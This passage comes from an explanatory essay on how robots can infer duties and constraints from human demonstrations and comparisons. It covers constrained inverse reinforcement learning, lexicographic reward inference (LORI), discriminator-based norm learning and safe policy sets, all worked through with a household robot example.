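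In the hall, the robot begins with no constraints and goes left through the private room. The person never does this, so the learner forbids the private room. The robot then takes the shortcut, and the learner forbids that too. In the third round the robot goes right, and the loop ends with the correct duties. But the learner could equally have forbidden going left in the first round. The robot would still have tried the shortcut next and then gone right, and the loop would have ended with the wrong duties.

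Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason. The usual remedy is to prefer the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that finding the smallest set is intractable, so algorithms build it greedily. Preferring the smallest set doesn't help in the hall, since both explanations contain two constraints.

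Scobee and Sastry's likelihood breaks the tie in favour of the wrong explanation. Their model makes the probability of each permitted course of action proportional to the exponential of its return. Under this model, if the person may go left and finish properly, she does so with probability e^2.7/(e^6.4 + e^2.7), or about 2.4%. If she may not go left, she goes right every time. After 100 mornings on which she always went right, the explanation that forbids going left has more than 11 times the likelihood of the true one. The greedy version also starts by forbidding going left, because that eliminates slightly more probability than forbidding the private room alone.

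If people choose as the model assumes, a person's consistency is evidence of an extra duty. The model will therefore assign an extra duty to a person who reliably picks the better of two permitted routes.

A second day with different mission rewards would settle the matter. If finishing properly in B earned 10 that day, she would go left and finish properly, for a return of 9. The designer would then know that she is allowed to go left, and that something keeps her out of the private room, which would have earned her 18. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* uses this kind of variety to look for one constraint that explains behaviour across several tasks.

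### When the task reward is unknown too

A human carer doesn't have the robot's mission reward. She may let the person she cares for linger over coffee because she enjoys the conversation. A learner that assumes she is trying to finish quickly will conclude that some duty forbids hurrying. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that constraint inference methods generally assume a known reward because, without one, various combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same demonstrations.

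Some methods learn both. In the bi-level form that Liu and colleagues describe, the upper level chooses a task reward r that makes the demonstrations as likely as possible. For each r, the lower level chooses a cost c that minimises

( best achievable return under r − c, plus a bonus for randomness ) + ( the demonstrator's total cost under c )

The first part favours costs that penalise the learner's best policy, and the second favours costs that the demonstrator avoids. These two levels are steps in an inference and don't correspond to the two levels of the lexicographic problem. The formula doesn't rank c above r.

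Learning both the mission and the duties makes the ambiguity worse. If the mission is unknown, a reward of 1 for going right explains the behaviour of the person in the hall without any duties. Liu and Zhu, who developed the bi-level form, assume that both functions are weighted sums of known features. This makes the lower-level problem strictly convex, so the algorithm converges to a unique constraint, but only because the assumption excludes alternatives that also fit the demonstrations.

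*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming a known reward and a single type of demonstrator. Its method, MOCI, groups demonstrations and learns separate reward weights for each group, along with the constraints that all groups share. This suits household duties fairly well, because several carers may differ in how much they like to chat while all keeping out of the private room.

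### Learning a ranking from comparisons

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, infer the ranking of the rewards. Their method, LORI, needs somebody to say which outcome in each pair is better, and doesn't learn from raw demonstrations.

For each reward r_i, the model has a threshold ε_i, below which a difference hardly counts, and a number α_i for how consistent the judgements are. The probability that outcome x is significantly better than y on that reward is

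P(x better on i) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −α_i·( r_i(x) − r_i(y) − ε_i ) ) )

The probability that x is significantly worse has the same form with x and y exchanged, and whatever remains is the probability that they tie. With two rewards, the probability that the person prefers x is

P(x better on 1) + P(tie on 1) × P(x better on 2)

For example, let duty be the first reward and the mission the second, with α = 10 and ε = 0.5 for both. Going right earns 0.9 more on duty than the private room, so the model predicts a 0.98 probability that the person prefers going right, although it earns 11.6 less for the mission. Going right and going left tie on duty with probability 0.99, and the model then favours going right because it earns more for the mission.

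LORI adjusts the rewards and thresholds by gradient descent until the observed comparisons are as likely as possible. It also learns which reward comes first, because the search includes every order.

In the first test, a simulated clinician decides when to give chemotherapy. The first priority is to keep the average white blood cell count above 5, and the second is to shrink the tumour. The clinician's decisions are random half the time. After training on 1,000 comparisons of simulated treatments, LORI predicted further comparisons with 92.4% accuracy. T-REX, which learns a single reward from the same comparisons, reached 89.1%, and Bayesian IRL, which learns from the clinician's flawed demonstrations, reached 88.1%. The expert model rated the results of LORI's policy above the clinician's 71.5% of the time, compared with 65.7% for T-REX and 75.1% for the truly optimal policy. But the comparisons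 were generated with LORI's own probability model and two ranked rewards, so the test shows that LORI can recover a ranking when one exists, but doesn't show that real clinicians rank their goals this way.

The second test used real liver transplant decisions made in the United States in 2019, covering 4,070 patients and about 2.45 million implied comparisons. LORI's first reward depended almost entirely on need, meaning how soon a patient would die without a transplant, and its second almost entirely on benefit. If two patients' need differed by more than about 65 days, LORI's rewards favoured the patient with greater need, regardless of benefit. Under T-REX's single reward, a large enough benefit could always outweigh need. LORI's rewards fit the actual procedure better, since hospitals receive offers for their sickest patients first and clinicians then accept or decline partly on expected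 benefit.

The thresholds can make preferences cyclic. Hüyük and colleagues give an example with ε = 1 for both rewards and three outcomes with reward pairs (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2). The model prefers the first outcome to the second and the second to the third, because each gap of 0.6 on the first reward is too small to count much. But it prefers the third to the first, because that gap is 1.2, which exceeds the threshold. A designer looking for an outcome preferred to both of the others would therefore find none.

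Comparisons are especially useful for inferring duties because nobody has to perform the behaviours being compared. A family can say that walking in on somebody is worse than taking the long way round, even if no carer has ever walked in on anyone. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) also infers several rewards from preferences, but it aims for Pareto-optimal trade-offs, in which no objective can improve without another getting worse, rather than a strict ranking of objectives.

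### Learning norms with a discriminator

Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two neural networks against each other. A discriminator estimates whether an action came from a human demonstration or from the agent:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a|s) )

Here π(a|s) is the agent's probability of taking action a in state s, and f is the function that the discriminator learns. It becomes large for actions that people take more often than the agent does, so it can serve as a reward for behaving like them. The agent then maximises the expected discounted sum of

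λ·( f(s, a) − log π(a|s) ) + (1 − λ)·r0(s, a)

where r0 is the known goal reward and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the norms. (Peschl calls r0 the primary goal.)

The test takes place in a burning warehouse, represented as a grid. The agent earns its goal reward by standing on a particular tile. It can also rescue lost workers, who wander around the warehouse, by moving onto their squares within 100 steps, but r0 does not reward these rescues. In ten human demonstrations, people head for the workers and ignore the tile. After a million training steps with λ = 0.1, the agent rescued workers and spent its remaining time on the tile. Peschl tried several values of λ and describes the results as preliminary.

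This shows that a neural network can learn a norm from very few examples when the demonstrations contain little else. The carer's demonstrations are harder to use, because she makes breakfast and respects her duties at the same time, and f would reward both. The method also uses a weighted sum, so a large enough goal reward could still lead the agent to leave a worker behind. Peschl names conflicting norms as a further difficulty and, in a thesis from the same year (Peschl, 2021), addresses it with a method called MORAL, which combines a diverse set of norms into one Pareto-optimal policy. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues argue in *MORAL* that a single learned reward makes it difficult to trade off different aims. That is a reason to learn several rewards, but MORAL doesn't put them in strict order.

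### Using the reward in another building

Liu and colleagues give an example of a learned penalty that fails in a new environment. Suppose a short route through a certain place earns 10 and a longer one earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the longer one. Either a penalty of 1.5 for the place or a constraint forbidding it would explain this. In a new environment, the longer route earns only 8. The short route still earns 8.5 after the penalty, so the agent takes it, whereas the constraint would have kept the agent out. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise argues that learned rewards transfer well only if the learner treats safety explicitly.

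Ranking the learned penalty first, instead of adding it to the mission reward, also solves this problem, but not if the learned reward is one of the strange alternatives. Suppose that in a second building the right-hand door is locked, the left-hand door leads to C, and the proper course is to go left and finish there. Under the alternative reward in the table above, that course is worth 3.2 − 0.9 = 2.3, while the shortcut is worth 4.9. A robot that maximised this reward first would take the shortcut, although the same reward gave exactly the right duties in the first building.

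Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that may also depend on where an action leads. Wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can take any average value in the new one. For example, a corridor might lead to the kitchen or a private room with equal probability. A penalty of 1 for the private room and a penalty of 1 for the kitchen both average 0.5, so nobody's behaviour in that building can distinguish them. In a building where the corridor always leads to the private room, only the first penalty applies.

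Demonstrations from several buildings reduce the ambiguity, because a candidate reward has to fit all of them. Seeing a carer go left in the second building rules out the alternative in the table. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data always helps when each contains information the other lacks, and they suggest data from several environments as a promising case.

### Acting on a set of candidates

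A designer doesn't have to pick one reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), for example, approaches the problem through the whole set of feasible rewards. If several candidates remain, the robot can restrict itself to the actions that all of them permit:

| State | Duties forbid the shortcut and the private room | Duties forbid the shortcut and going left | Permitted by both |
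|---|---|---|---|
| A | left, right | right | right |
| B | finish properly | finish properly, private room | finish properly |
| C | finish properly | finish properly | finish properly |

The robot goes right and behaves properly even if somebody puts it in B. If the true duty reward is among the candidates, this policy is safe, because a policy that takes only optimal actions is optimal. However, it can lose some mission reward. If finishing in C earned only 1, the robot would get 1.9 by going right instead of the 2.7 available on the left.

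Under strict priority, a designer can get the same result by averaging the candidate rewards, provided that every state has at least one action that they all permit. A policy that is best for every candidate is then also best for the average, and any other policy scores lower. The weights don't matter as long as none is zero, so even an unlikely candidate can rule out an action. However, a learner with a tolerance of 0.01 would ignore a candidate that contributed a penalty of only 0.001. Where no action satisfies every candidate, the average trades one possible duty against another, and the robot should probably stop and ask.

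The robot's caution depends on which candidate rewards the designer admits. If every reward that fits the demonstrations counts, almost anything the person didn't do scores badly under some candidate, and the robot can only imitate her. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, make this precise for duties that limit expected totals. If two policies respect such limits, so does any policy whose visit frequencies are a mixture of theirs. The robot may therefore use any policy whose frequencies are a mixture of the demonstrated ones. Lindner and colleagues prove that this is the largest set guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

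In the hall, one person who goes right gives the robot a single policy to copy. If a second person goes left to look at the plants and finishes properly, the mixtures of their two policies form exactly the edge of the tetrahedron where the duty return is 0. The designer doesn't need to know why either person chose her route, or whether she chose well. The demonstrators only have to be safe, but the robot needs varied and fairly competent ones to find good policies for new missions.

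Lindner and colleagues also show why ordinary IRL can be unsafe here. With a duty threshold of −0.45, the best policy in the hall is a mixture of going right and cutting through the private room. Any single reward that makes this mixture optimal also makes it optimal to cut through the private room every time, which breaks the limit. In experiments on grids and in a driving simulation, their method learned safe behaviour that carried over to other tasks, while IRL-based methods were often unsafe.

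The guarantee holds only if the demonstrators respected their duties and those duties are limits on totals. Some duties, such as "always go in the same direction", cannot be expressed this way. A policy that breaks this duty can have the same frequencies as a mixture of always going left and always going right.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* takes a middle course by having the designer supply a class of plausible constraints. If the class contains only rules of the form "never enter this room", a few demonstrations can let the robot do many things no one has shown it. But if the carer's recorded mornings include no fasting day, and no rule in the class mentions fasting, every candidate rule will put medication after breakfast, and the robot will have no reason to ask.
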